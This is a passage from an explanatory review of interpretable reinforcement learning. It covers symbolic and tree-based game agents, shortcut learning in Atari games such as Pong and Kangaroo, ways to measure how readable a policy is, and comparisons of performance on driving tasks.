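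None of these agents plays Seaquest well. *Agent57* (2020) lists an average human score of 42,055 and a score of almost a million for its own deep agent. Using that human score, the symbolic version of NEXUS has a human-normalised score of about 5%, although scores from a reimplemented game may not be fully comparable.

In Crafter, NEXUS learned all five skills at once, while PQN learned only some of them. NEXUS performed about as well or better when the researchers removed the need to drink. In Pong, Breakout and Freeway, it performed similarly to the deep agents, but these games hardly need skills. In Freeway, where the player crosses a road, the "move up" skill is almost the same as pressing the joystick forward.

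### Ready-made objects and corrected code

NEXUS received its objects directly from the games. Emunds and colleagues tested the effect of errors by giving each object a 10% chance of going undetected and adding noise with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Agents trained with these errors did only slightly worse in Seaquest and sometimes better in Kangaroo. When the errors appeared only at test time, all agents lost much of their score in Seaquest, though the symbolic and neuro-symbolic versions still rescued relatively many divers. An undetected object kept its last known position instead of disappearing, which makes this test milder than the one for BlendRL.

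The language model's code also needed correction. One of GPT-4o's draft functions for Seaquest counted the divers on board as six minus the number of diver positions in the object list. If that list covers the divers in the water, as its name suggests, the function would treat the submarine as full whenever there were no divers in the water. Emunds and colleagues used the game's own counter instead. They also dropped a separate skill for avoiding obstacles, changed the rewards for fighting and surfacing, set the distance and oxygen thresholds, and reordered the rules. They wrote all the skill rewards for Crafter themselves and derived the neuro-symbolic rules by hand in every game. GPT-4o's main contributions were therefore the list of skills and the overall structure of the rules.

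Some of this correction can be automated. In *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes skills, along with what each requires and produces, and revises these proposals after seeing the agent's first successful attempts. In a version of Crafter, the model first assumed that collecting a diamond took 19 pieces of wood, 11 of stone and 3 of iron, when 9, 5 and 1 were enough. The agent found a diamond in 88% of games with corrections and 67% without them. When the researchers doubled the iron needed for a pickaxe, success fell to 5% without further correction and recovered to 86% with it. The method checks whether a skill's description matches the game, but the skills themselves remain neural networks.

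### Why a skill is active and how it acts

Emunds and colleagues claim that their rules show why a skill is active and that the reward function shows what the skill was trained to achieve. They do not claim to explain how the skill chooses its movements, and they say that their counts of rules and checks leave out the neural networks. They leave it to future work to study whether people understand NEXUS agents better.

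This claim is reasonable, and knowing the goal is useful. If the submarine surfaces with only two divers on board, someone reading the symbolic rules can trace this to low oxygen and, if the threshold is too cautious, change one number. But the networks choose every movement, so only the symbolic meta-policy is intrinsically interpretable, not NEXUS as a whole.

A skill may also fail to do what its reward was meant to teach, especially in unfamiliar situations. In Kangaroo, for example, the symbolic agent climbed much less far once the monkeys and coconuts were removed, even though its rules correctly gave no grounds for selecting the skill for handling enemies. The navigation network may have behaved differently on a screen without enemies, or the agent may have spent more time collecting fruit. Finding out which would require experiments on the skills, as with any other deep agent, because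 the explanation can't be determined from the rules alone.

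## Finding and correcting shortcuts in a policy

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not what the task is about. In CoinRun, for example, a platform game in which the player has to reach a coin, the coin always lay at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved it, trained agents ignored it and headed for the end of the level. This behavior could not be detected from training scores, because going for the coin and going for the end earned the same reward.

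### Watching the wrong paddle in Pong

Delfosse and colleagues found a shortcut in Pong by reading the decision tree of a SCoBot that had the full list of concepts. In the state they examined, the tree selected its action using the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. They then found that the game makes the opponent follow the ball's height with a small delay. To measure how closely, they had a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The Pearson correlation between the two heights was 99.6%, and the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, was 99.5%.

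With a correlation this high, training hardly penalises the wrong cue. Suppose the ball's height varies evenly over the roughly 156 pixels of the paddle's range, which gives a standard deviation of about 45 pixels. The typical error of a linear estimate based on the opponent's height is then

45 · √(1 − 0.996²) ≈ 4 pixels

The paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an agent that centres its paddle on this estimate will usually still hit the ball. In the Pong frame used earlier, both cues lead to the same move. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the opponent may be the more reliable cue because the ball flickers. It is unclear why flicker would affect a SCoBot, which gets its positions from the game's memory.

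The heat maps of deep agents had not revealed the shortcut. For both PPO and DQN agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope for an agent that does not rely on a shortcut.

Delfosse and colleagues then tested agents trained on ordinary Pong in a version where the opponent is invisible but still plays. Both the deep agents and the SCoBots fell to about the level of random play. The heat maps had correctly highlighted the opponent's paddle as important, but they could not show that the agents relied on it to position their own paddle.

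Heat maps can be more informative when researchers compare many of them. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracked agents' attention throughout training on three custom versions of Pong. The agents attended first to the displayed scores, then to the ball, then to the opponent's paddle and finally to their own. The last shift coincided with better play. In versions with two balls, the reward affected which ball the agents attended to. Such comparisons can show that an agent attends to an unexpected object, but not how it uses the object's position.

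### Three ways to correct the Pong agent

Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the SCoBot. The new agent could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. It wins by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggles to catch, so it doesn't need to see where the opponent is.

An extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also kept agents from relying on the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues had originally added it because a beginner in Pong rarely scores. A random agent needs about 2,230 steps to win a point, and the extra reward reduced this to about 820 for an agent starting to learn.

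Kohler and colleagues made the third correction without retraining, by replacing the opponent's height with the ball's height in one of the tests in a Pong program.

Removing an object is the least selective of the three corrections. It is safe only if the object is never useful, and a stronger Pong player might well use the opponent's position to aim away from it. Changing a single test still lets the rest of the policy use that position.

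INSIGHT's formula for Pong seems to have the same weakness, since one of its decisions was more sensitive to the opponent's paddle than to the ball. Luo and colleagues suspect that the agent exploits the opponent's fixed behaviour, and they conclude that people should inspect learned policies by hand. However, one decision is weak evidence, and a test with an opponent that behaves differently would be more convincing. The reliance on the opponent was also much harder to spot than in the SCoBot's tree, because it only became clear when GPT-4 used gradients to explain the decision.

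### A correction that doesn't require naming the cue

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, dispute that correcting the Pong agent requires symbols at all. Their method, OCCAM, removes everything except the objects from each frame and gives the result to an ordinary convolutional network. One version keeps the objects' appearance, and others replace them with plain boxes. In the test with a "lazy" opponent, the opponent stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. The table shows scores for agents trained only on ordinary Pong:

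| Input to the network | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full frames | 21 | −4.4 | – |
| Objects without background | 21 | 20.0 | 21 |
| White boxes | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Boxes coloured by type | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| A separate image for each type | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| Object list | 21 | −21.0 | −20.9 |

The lazy opponent is a better test than the hidden one for agents that see images. A frame without an opponent looks unlike anything in training, which could confuse a network even if it doesn't rely on the opponent. With a lazy opponent, each frame looks normal and only the relation between ball and opponent changes.

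Nobody had to identify the opponent as the wrong cue, and the masked frames still showed the opponent. The network with an object list did worst, so a list of named objects does not prevent shortcuts by itself. It may make this one easier to learn, because the list gives the opponent's height as a single number.

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues think masking helps because convolutional networks are biased towards information that is close together in the image, and the ball is the object that touches the paddle. This is plausible, but the network given full frames had the same bias and still failed, so removing the background must matter too.

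Masking is not a general solution. In Freeway, scores still dropped sharply when the cars behaved differently. In Riverraid, masking hides the river, and on a variation called Linear River, masked agents scored 2,700 to 2,950, compared with 6,689 for the agent that saw full frames.

A masked agent's policy is also still unreadable, so it may have other shortcuts that nobody has thought to test for. Testing these agents against a lazy opponent was obvious only because someone had read a decision tree and noticed the problem.

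### The wrong goal in Kangaroo

In Kangaroo, agents tended to stay on the lowest floor and punch monkeys instead of climbing to the joey. Delfosse and colleagues call the game's reward ill-defined because punching monkeys yields more reward than rescuing the joey.

They added a reward that they describe as based on the distance to the joey. Their code actually rewards the route. It numbers the platforms from 0 at the top to 3 at the bottom and pays

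even-numbered platform: leftward movement + upward movement / 5

odd-numbered platform: rightward movement + upward movement / 5

Agents with this reward completed the level, while deep agents and unguided SCoBots did not. The guided agents also scored higher in the game than the unguided ones, 4,050 compared with 2,777. If the intended behaviour earns a higher score, the other agents may have failed partly because they never discovered the climb, and not only because the game rewards the wrong behaviour.

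### Why the skier stopped

In Skiing, as described earlier, the agent learned to stop between the flags when Delfosse and colleagues rewarded its position relative to them, and a further reward for speed corrected this. The agent probably stopped because it could collect the first extra reward at every step by staying there. The main text of the paper also gives the flag reward in a different form, based on the change in distance since the previous step:

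extra reward = Σ [distance to flag now − distance to flag one step ago] + downhill speed

The sum is over the two flags. A reward for change is zero when the skier stands still, so this form removes the incentive to stop even without the speed term.

The final score is about 83% on a scale where random play is 0% and the human reference is 100%, though Delfosse and colleagues say it reaches human level.

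### What readability contributed to each correction

The problems in Kangaroo and Skiing were noticeable without a readable policy. Anyone watching could see the kangaroo punching monkeys on the bottom floor or the skier standing still, and the original Skiing agents scored worse than random play.

The named objects made the extra rewards easy to write, since each reward is a short formula over object positions and speeds. But these formulas use the object list, not the decision tree, so a deep agent could learn from the same rewards while still choosing its actions from pixels. The comparison does not include such an agent, so it is unclear how much the readable policy contributed to the improvement. In Kangaroo, the guided agents also received only the two closest objects and lost 10 of their 18 actions, which makes the effect of the reward even harder to isolate.

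The tree was more useful for checking the corrected Skiing agent. In one state, the agent turns right because the signed distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels, so it is steering by the flags as intended.

The Pong example is much better evidence for readable policies. The agent looked competent to anyone watching, and neither the score nor the heat maps had revealed the problem. It was visible in the tree, and removing one named object corrected it without any extra reward.

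### Testing agents on easier games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) investigated how common such failures are. They built HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari changes values in the console's memory during play. For example, it makes the Pong opponent lazy by checking the ball's horizontal speed and resetting the opponent to its previous height while the ball is moving towards the agent.

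Most variations make the game easier or change only its appearance. If an agent does badly in a harder game, the difficulty alone may explain it. Difficulty is a much less plausible explanation if people find the new version easier.

The researchers therefore recruited people online to play 15 games, with one variation of each. Participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15. The paper gives the number of participants as both 128 and 134. The right number is probably 128, because according to the appendix 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, for example of those who had stopped playing. This is only eight or nine people per game.

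People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. The table shows some of these results alongside two deep agents, PPO and IMPALA. IMPALA is a method that collects experience from many copies of a game in parallel. Each cell gives the score in the original game, followed by the score in the variation:

| Variation | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
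| Pong, lazy opponent | −15.2 → −12.2 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 17.7 → 35.8 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

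Everyone played the variation last, so practice may account for some of the improvement, but it is unlikely to explain the fivefold increase in Kangaroo. The participants were also beginners and at first scored far below the agents in most of these games. The study therefore shows that people adapt better to these changes, but it does not show that they play better overall.

IMPALA lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the other deep agents generally did worse. The measure subtracts the score of random play in each version, which sometimes gives odd results. Bowling appears to be one of the ten games even though IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62, because random play's score rose from 63 to 90. Over a larger set of variations, IMPALA's average stayed above that of expert human players. IMPALA also coped well with the lazy opponent in Pong, so deep agents do not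 always learn that shortcut, although IMPALA was a weaker Pong player to begin with.

### SCoBots on the easier games

SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, about 20%. The tree-based agents lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games.

This result is encouraging for readable policies, but there are reasons for caution. In some games SCoBots had lower scores to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall. In ordinary Breakout they scored below 40, compared with 391 for PPO. Changes of colour also hardly affect an agent that gets object positions from the console's memory. A SCoBot that had to find the red boxer in the pixels might do worse. And in Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts, the agents with object lists also scored no points.

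The drops in score don't fully support Blüml, Tatai and colleagues' conclusion that agents consistently learn shortcuts, because agents can fail on an easier game for several reasons. In Boxing, a network may not recognise a red player. In Seaquest, removing the enemies also removes the points for shooting them, so an agent that never learned to rescue divers has no other way to score. Emunds and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tested NEXUS and several deep agents on Seaquest. In Pong, the agent has the right goal but relies on the wrong object. The score falls in all three games, so finding the cause requires further experiments or a policy that people can read.

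Readable agents learn shortcuts too. The SCoBot's tree depended on the opponent, as the deep agents seem to have done, and it failed as badly as they did when the opponent disappeared. Its advantage was that people could see the dependence and knew what to remove.

### Does the reader have to know which cue is wrong?

One objection is that reading a policy helps only people who already know which cues are wrong. The tree doesn't show that relying on the distance between the paddles is a mistake, and someone unfamiliar with Pong might think it sensible to track the opponent.

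The Pong case partly answers this. Delfosse and colleagues did not know beforehand that the opponent follows the ball, but the common knowledge that a Pong player should watch the ball was enough to make them suspect the tree. Hiding the opponent then confirmed the suspicion. But few tasks are as familiar as Pong. If an agent controlled a chemical plant or chose drug doses, even an expert might not know whether an unexpected variable was a shortcut or a real discovery.

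The people who found the Pong shortcut had also designed the agent, so their success is weak evidence of how well other readers would do. A better test would be to plant known faults in agents and measure how many people find them, and how quickly, with and without a readable policy.

No such comparison seems to exist yet. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs in Agents*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) review earlier studies and find none that compares several explanation methods on a controlled set of faults. The closest studies they describe test post hoc explanations. In one, by Olson and colleagues in 2021, non-experts tried to identify the flaw in a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship's position. The share who succeeded rose from 57% to 90% after they saw counterfactual states, which are altered game situations in which the agent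 would act differently.

*ASQ-IT* (2023) planted faults in a simulated driving agent. The car drove normally until a trigger occurred, such as being in the second lane and below another car. Then a different policy took over that either preferred the top lane or tried to hit other cars. Participants looked for the fault by either querying the agent's behaviour interactively or using a fixed summary. According to Rachum and colleagues, interactive querying made participants better at identifying the fault.

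Other research studies readable policies but not whether people can find faults in them. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave people a decision tree, a decision list or a simple network for Cart-Pole and asked them to predict its action in five states. Predicting what a policy will do is a different skill from noticing that it acts for a bad reason. A person could predict every move of the Pong tree without asking why the ball is missing from it.

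Rachum and colleagues propose a benchmark called EvalXRL to fill this gap, though they have not yet run it. A language model that writes code would receive a faulty agent and one explanation method, which it could use repeatedly within a budget. It would then try to repair the agent, and the explanation method's score would be the repaired agent's performance. The planned faults include a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high, and a cooling system that trained on summer weather but has to work in winter.

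The benchmark would also measure how well the language model does without any explanation method. This baseline is important because a capable programmer may find many faults by running experiments or reading the training code. In ALMANACS, an earlier benchmark in which a language model predicted another model's behaviour, none of the explanation methods did better than giving no explanation.

Even EvalXRL might not settle whether people find shortcuts more easily in intrinsically interpretable policies. Rachum and colleagues mention VIPER's trees as one kind of explanation, but a tree that only describes a faulty network may not reproduce the fault. A more direct test would be to train a tree and a network on a game with a known shortcut, check that both learned it, and compare how often people find it in each.

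## Measuring interpretability and its cost in performance

Few experiments test whether people understand a policy, and most papers infer that they can from the policy's form. Saulières, for example, calls a policy "inherently understandable" if it is interpretable by its form, such as a set of rules or an equation. But form alone is weak evidence. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, point out that a neural network is also a program, in a language whose instructions add layers and units. Qian and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man policies are decision trees, but nobody knows what their features mean.

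Researchers have not agreed on how to measure interpretability. In their 2024 workshop paper, Kohler and colleagues called the lack of definitions the biggest challenge in interpretable reinforcement learning. They also noted a lack of tools for comparing different kinds of policy, such as trees and programs.

### Size and effort per decision

The most common measures count a policy's parts, such as nodes, leaves or rules. Ringer and Tokic count leaves but acknowledge that they don't know how well this reflects what people find understandable. A count of parts relates to reading the whole policy, which is Lipton's second sense of simulatability. The length of the path through the tree matters more for his first sense, which is computing one action.

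The two can rank policies in opposite orders. The table below compares three policies for a task with two inputs and three actions, such as Mountain Car. The network has two layers of four units, and an operation is one multiplication, addition or comparison.

| Policy | Operations for one action | Numbers in the whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear policy | 14 | 9 |
| Full decision tree of depth 7 | 7 | 127 |
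| Small neural network | 82 | 47 |

The tree needs the least work per action but has the most numbers to read. The table understates the tree's advantage per action, because people compare two numbers much faster than they multiply them.

Neither measure depends on whether the inputs are meaningful, so a tree over unnamed features gets the same result as one over positions and speeds. A count can also leave out important parts of the agent. For example, the version of NEXUS with the fewest rules used a neural network to make the final choice of skill.

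### Rewriting policies as plain Python

In 2025, Kohler and colleagues proposed two measures that apply to any kind of policy. The time a computer needs to choose an action stands in for the effort of working out one action by hand, and the policy's size in bytes stands in for the effort of reading all of it. Before measuring, they "unfold" each policy by rewriting it as plain Python that carries out every operation in sequence.

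One of their examples is a linear policy for Mountain Car. With p for the car's position and v for its velocity, the policy computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

score(push left) = 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575

score(do nothing) = −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630

score(push right) = −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

At position −0.5 and velocity 0.02, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the policy pushes right. If the velocity is −0.02 instead, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, and the policy pushes left. In both states, the policy pushes the car in the direction it is already moving.

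A programmer would normally run this policy with a single line:

action = policy.predict(s)

The same line would run a network with two layers of 16 units, which needs 336 multiplications for this task instead of 6. The software library can also do many operations at once, so the running time depends heavily on software and hardware. When Kohler and colleagues measured policies in this form, policies of the same class got nearly the same results even if they had very different numbers of parameters. This contradicts user studies from other areas of machine learning, in which people did not find large and small trees equally interpretable. Measurements of the rewritten policies did reflect differences in size.

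Kohler and colleagues raise the same objection to earlier speed comparisons, including Luo and colleagues' comparison of neural networks with logic rules. If one policy uses fast array operations and the other runs step by step, the difference in their run times may have little to do with how hard the policies are to follow.

The method is less suitable for programs with loops, because the length of an unfolded loop depends on the state. The one-line staircase program is readable because its loop replaces a long list of actions, which unfolding would write out in full.

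### Results from 40,000 distilled policies

Kohler and colleagues applied their measures to about 40,000 policies distilled from published neural networks. The distilled policies were linear policies, ordinary and oblique trees with 4 to 128 nodes, and networks with at most 16 units per layer. The tasks were eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games with object lists from OCAtari. For each task, they kept the highest-return policy of each class and ran it for another 100 episodes.

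Trees were more interpretable than networks when interpretability was measured by time, but when it was measured by size, a network could be more interpretable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The table above shows the same reversal, which is consistent with Lipton's warning about deep trees.

A small network best combined performance and interpretability in LunarLander, and a tree did so in Pong, whichever measure the researchers used, so no class of policy was best everywhere. In Pong, simpler students succeeded while more complex ones failed, which shows that a readable policy can perform better.

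None of the students solved Seaquest, where the state has 180 numbers and the threshold for success was 2,000 points. The small networks failed too, so the need for readability does not fully explain the result. INSIGHT's formula averaged 2,666 points, above that threshold, although it learned in a different way and may be too long to read.

The researchers also trained a model to predict a good policy's interpretability from properties of its task. The number of state dimensions was the best predictor, with an importance of 81% for computing time and 36% for size. This is partly because of how they measured interpretability. To choose an action, a linear policy needs 6 multiplications in Mountain Car but 3,240 in Seaquest, which has 180 inputs and 18 actions. The extra inputs would slow the policy down even if most of them were useless. A sparse policy could ignore the useless inputs, but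 Kohler and colleagues did not study sparsity.

About 35,000 of the policies were for classic control, 5,000 for simulated robots and only 400 for Atari games. The total of 40,000 therefore makes the evidence about the hardest tasks look more extensive than it is.

### Verification time

Another measure is how long a computer takes to prove that a policy has a given property. VIPER's Pong tree was much faster to verify than a network. But Kohler and colleagues object that trees and networks require different verification software, so the times are hard to compare.

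They therefore tested only networks, all with the same tool. For each task, they generated 500 random questions about whether any state in a given range could lead to an action in a given range, and kept those where the answer was no. They found that verification time grew exponentially as the networks became less interpretable by their measures. This supports using their measures to compare networks with each other, but does not show that trees are easier to understand.

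For trees, there is a mathematical reason to expect fast verification. Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, introduced interpretable continuous control trees, or ICCTs. Each test in an ICCT compares one feature with a threshold, and each leaf has a linear formula instead of a fixed action. In one leaf of a tree for LunarLander, the formulas are

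main engine = 2.1 · angle + 0.2

side engine = 9.8 · angle − 0.5

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a car never accelerates at more than 5 m/s² when a person is within 5 metres. Each leaf covers a box of states, as in VIPER's trees. Within a box, a linear formula reaches its maximum when features with positive weights are at their upper limits and those with negative weights are at their lower limits, so the computer only has to calculate one maximum per leaf. With n tests and d features, this takes time proportional to n · d, while the corresponding problem for common neural networks is NP-complete.

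This is an advantage for safety, but it makes verification time a poor measure of human understanding. A computer could check a tree with a million leaves this way, even though no person could read it.

### Asking a language model to explain a program

Bashir and colleagues measure a program's interpretability by how well it can be reconstructed from a plain-language description. One copy of GPT-4 describes the program without technical jargon, and a second checks the description for jargon. A third copy receives only the description and the rules of the programming language, and tries to reconstruct the program. The score is how closely the best of five reconstructions matches the original program's behaviour.

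They first tested ten ordinary C programs, for tasks such as sorting and computing square roots, and deliberately unreadable programs from a programming contest that did the same tasks. Every ordinary program scored 1 and every unreadable one scored 0.

They then used policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build units and fight. The reconstructions of 20 computer-generated policies chose the same action as the original in about 94% of states. Adding 10 useless lines to each policy reduced this to 87%, and adding 23 reduced it to 73%. A different policy picked at random from the same collection also agreed with the original 73% of the time, so with 23 useless lines the descriptions were no more helpful than a random pick. Agreement also fell for policies written by people, from 98% to 85%, when they had more useless lines.

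These tests show that the score responds to clutter, but Bashir and colleagues did not compare it with people's understanding. They warn that GPT-4 may know more about strategy games than a beginner who wants to learn from the program. One of their sample descriptions also goes through the program's instructions in order and includes its numbers, so a high score may partly reflect accurate copying. A tree over unnamed features might score well for the same reason. Newer language models would probably reconstruct some programs that GPT-4 could not, which would raise the score without making those programs easier for people to read.

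Bashir and colleagues advise against training a system to maximise the score, because it might learn to produce programs whose descriptions evade the rules. They still consider user studies the gold standard.

### What user studies measured

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* reports a Cart-Pole study in which 15 participants each worked with a tree, a decision list and a network. Participants rated the tree and the list as significantly more interpretable and usable than the network, and were significantly faster with them. Silva and colleagues had simplified the network's weights to make the arithmetic easier. When they showed participants the full network afterwards, participants consistently said they would have given up.

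Paleja and colleagues ran a similar study with 34 people, using policies for simulated driving. Each participant calculated the outputs of an ICCT, a text version of an ICCT and a neural network for three different inputs. Each calculation had two answers, one for acceleration and one for changing lanes, so the maximum score was six per model. People were significantly more accurate with the ICCT than with the network. They were also faster with the ICCT and the text version than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable.

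Participants did not improve with practice. They were fastest and most accurate on the first input, perhaps because they later got tired or because the first question was easier. A picture of the traffic did not make the policies significantly easier to interpret either.

In both studies, people had to carry out a policy's calculations by hand, which unsurprisingly takes longer for a network. The results support computing time as a rough measure of the effort this takes, but they are weaker evidence that people understood how the agent behaves.

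*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a study that came closer to testing this. The 231 participants watched short videos of a simulated car on a highway and predicted what it would do next. Each answered four questions without help, then answered them again with one of four descriptions of the policy: a decision tree, a program of if-else statements, ordinary text or a simplified, indented text.

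People with the tree answered an estimated 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than people with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than people with the ordinary text. But participants rated the simplified text as more useful than either the tree or the program, so ratings are a poor substitute for testing what people can predict.

The best description also depended on the reader. People with little experience of computing predicted the car's actions better with simplified text than with a tree or a program. One participant called the program "functionally useless". A single interpretability score for a policy would therefore be misleading without specifying the policy's intended readers.

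Paleja and colleagues found no significant difference between their tree and their text. Their text followed the tree leaf by leaf, while people wrote the highway study's descriptions in their own words, which may explain why the results differ.

Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out the actions of a Ms. Pac-Man tree in four states and then rate their trust in it. The questions gave values for unnamed features, such as "Feature 2 = 6909.615". Someone could answer all four correctly by comparing numbers, without any idea what the agent was doing. It is also unclear which tree the participants used, because the printed questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, but the printed tree starts by testing feature 13.

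### Do readable policies have to perform worse?

Kohler and colleagues cite two results that support Rudin's view that readability need not reduce performance. One is the maze theorem of Mansour and colleagues. The other is a 2018 study in which Mania and colleagues found linear policies that could compete with deep networks on simulated robots.

The linear policies are good evidence that a policy much simpler than a deep network can be enough for a task, but they are not necessarily easy to understand. The half-cheetah robot has 17 inputs and 6 motors, so a linear policy for it has 102 weights, and each motor command can depend on all 17 inputs. A person could compute an action in a few minutes without learning much about how the robot runs.

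The opposing view is that readable policies lose more performance as tasks become more complex. Kohler and colleagues found that distilled policies almost always matched their teachers on classic control problems, but on average did not match them on robots or Atari games. These averages include policies with as few as four nodes, so some loss was to be expected. Glanois and colleagues argue in a 2024 survey that finding a readable policy for a large task is hard because it resembles writing a program automatically, which is NP-hard.

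Much of this disagreement arises because Rudin is mainly concerned with whether a good readable policy exists, while Glanois and colleagues are concerned with how hard it is to find. Both can be right. SYMPOL's results in LunarLander suggest that a good tree may exist even when a search fails to find one. Paleja and colleagues prove that a large enough ICCT can approximate any continuous policy, but their proof gives no upper bound on the size needed.

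When a readable policy beats a network, the network's training must have missed a better solution, because a large enough network can imitate the readable policy almost exactly. The result therefore doesn't show that readability raises the best achievable score. Restricting a policy can still help in practice because it leaves fewer ways to fit accidental details of training, which may be why simpler students did better in Pong.

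It is possible to measure the cost within one kind of policy by gradually relaxing the limits on its complexity. Paleja and colleagues did this for LunarLander with ICCTs that had eight leaves:

| Features allowed in each formula | Average return |
|---|---|
| 1 | 190 |
| 2 | 258 |
| 3 | 276 |
| All 8 | 301 |
| Neural network with 68,610 parameters | 299 |

Limiting each formula to two features lowers the average return by about 40 points, but the average is still well above 200, the return that counts as a successful landing. The drop may not matter to someone who only needs a safe landing.

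### Why published comparisons are often uneven

Most comparisons between readable and neural policies change several things at once. In the Atari studies, the readable agents often had ready-made objects and human guidance that the deep agents lacked, and some of the neural baselines were weak. These differences usually favour the readable policy.

Chance can also decide the ranking when there are only one to three training runs, as with INSIGHT and the pixel-to-rules version of SCoBots.

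Other choices can make a readable policy look worse than it needs to. For example, a distilled tree may perform badly because of flaws in the teacher or the imitation method.

### Driving and other tasks outside games

Readable policies are most obviously useful outside games. Kohler and colleagues describe early applications in healthcare as encouraging, including a 2022 framework for treating low blood pressure in intensive care. Paleja and colleagues compare trees and networks in detail on simulated driving. They gave both the same measurements, such as the positions and speeds of vehicles, and trained each kind of policy five times.

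The table shows average returns for trees with 16 leaves, except the distilled tree for the multi-lane road, which had 31. Each leaf of a distilled tree has a fixed action. The last column gives the return for the best of three network sizes.

| Task | ICCT, fixed actions | ICCT, two features per formula | Tree distilled with DAgger | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in a curving lane | 374 | 459 | 395 | 478 |
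| Smoothing traffic on a single-lane ring road | 120.5 | 121.9 | 121.5 | 121.8 |
| Smoothing traffic on a multi-lane ring road | 1,272 | 1,280 | 1,249 | 1,240 |
| Smoothing traffic on a figure-of-eight road | 1,004 | 1,089 | 1,114 | 1,104 |

Making the policy readable reduces performance only slightly in the three traffic tasks. The drop is larger in lane-keeping, especially for trees with fixed actions, probably because steering has to change smoothly with the curve. Letting each leaf use a formula with two features recovers most of the lost performance.

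Paleja and colleagues report that their trees outperform networks by up to 33% with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters. The 33% is for the multi-lane ring road and compares an ICCT with the average of the three networks, one of which was very small and did badly. The advantage over the best network is about 3%. The reduction in parameters is relative to the largest network, which was not the best one. The best network had 3,266 parameters, about 16 times as many as the two-feature ICCT, which had 205.

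The researchers also simulated a section of the I-94 highway in Michigan, where the car had to join from one ramp and leave by another. The best ICCT had four leaves and 49 parameters. Over ten test drives, it had an average return of 911 and made no unsafe lane changes. The three networks had returns between 897 and 907, and the largest network had one collision and braked hard twice.

However, Paleja and colleagues tested five trees on the same drives. The four other than the best one made between 7 and 30 unsafe lane changes, while the networks made 13, 0 and 3. A tree can evidently drive as well as a network here, but using a tree did not in itself make a policy safer. An engineer would still need to check each policy, which is much easier for a tree with four leaves.

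In a simulation of part of the I-280 highway in California, two of the six ICCTs had significantly higher returns than all three networks. Paleja and colleagues also ran an ICCT on one of 14 small physical robots driving in a figure eight. This showed that the policy can run on real hardware, but they did not compare it with a network in this demonstration.

Silva and colleagues tested a readable decision tree on a simulated task in which two drones track wildfires. The reward was the negative distance between drones and fires, so scores closer to zero are better. The tree scored −36.4 and the best network −86.7. But the printed tree never sends a drone south or east, because the simulated fires always spread from the southeast to the northwest. Anyone reading the tree could see before takeoff that a drone following it could not turn back if the wind changed.
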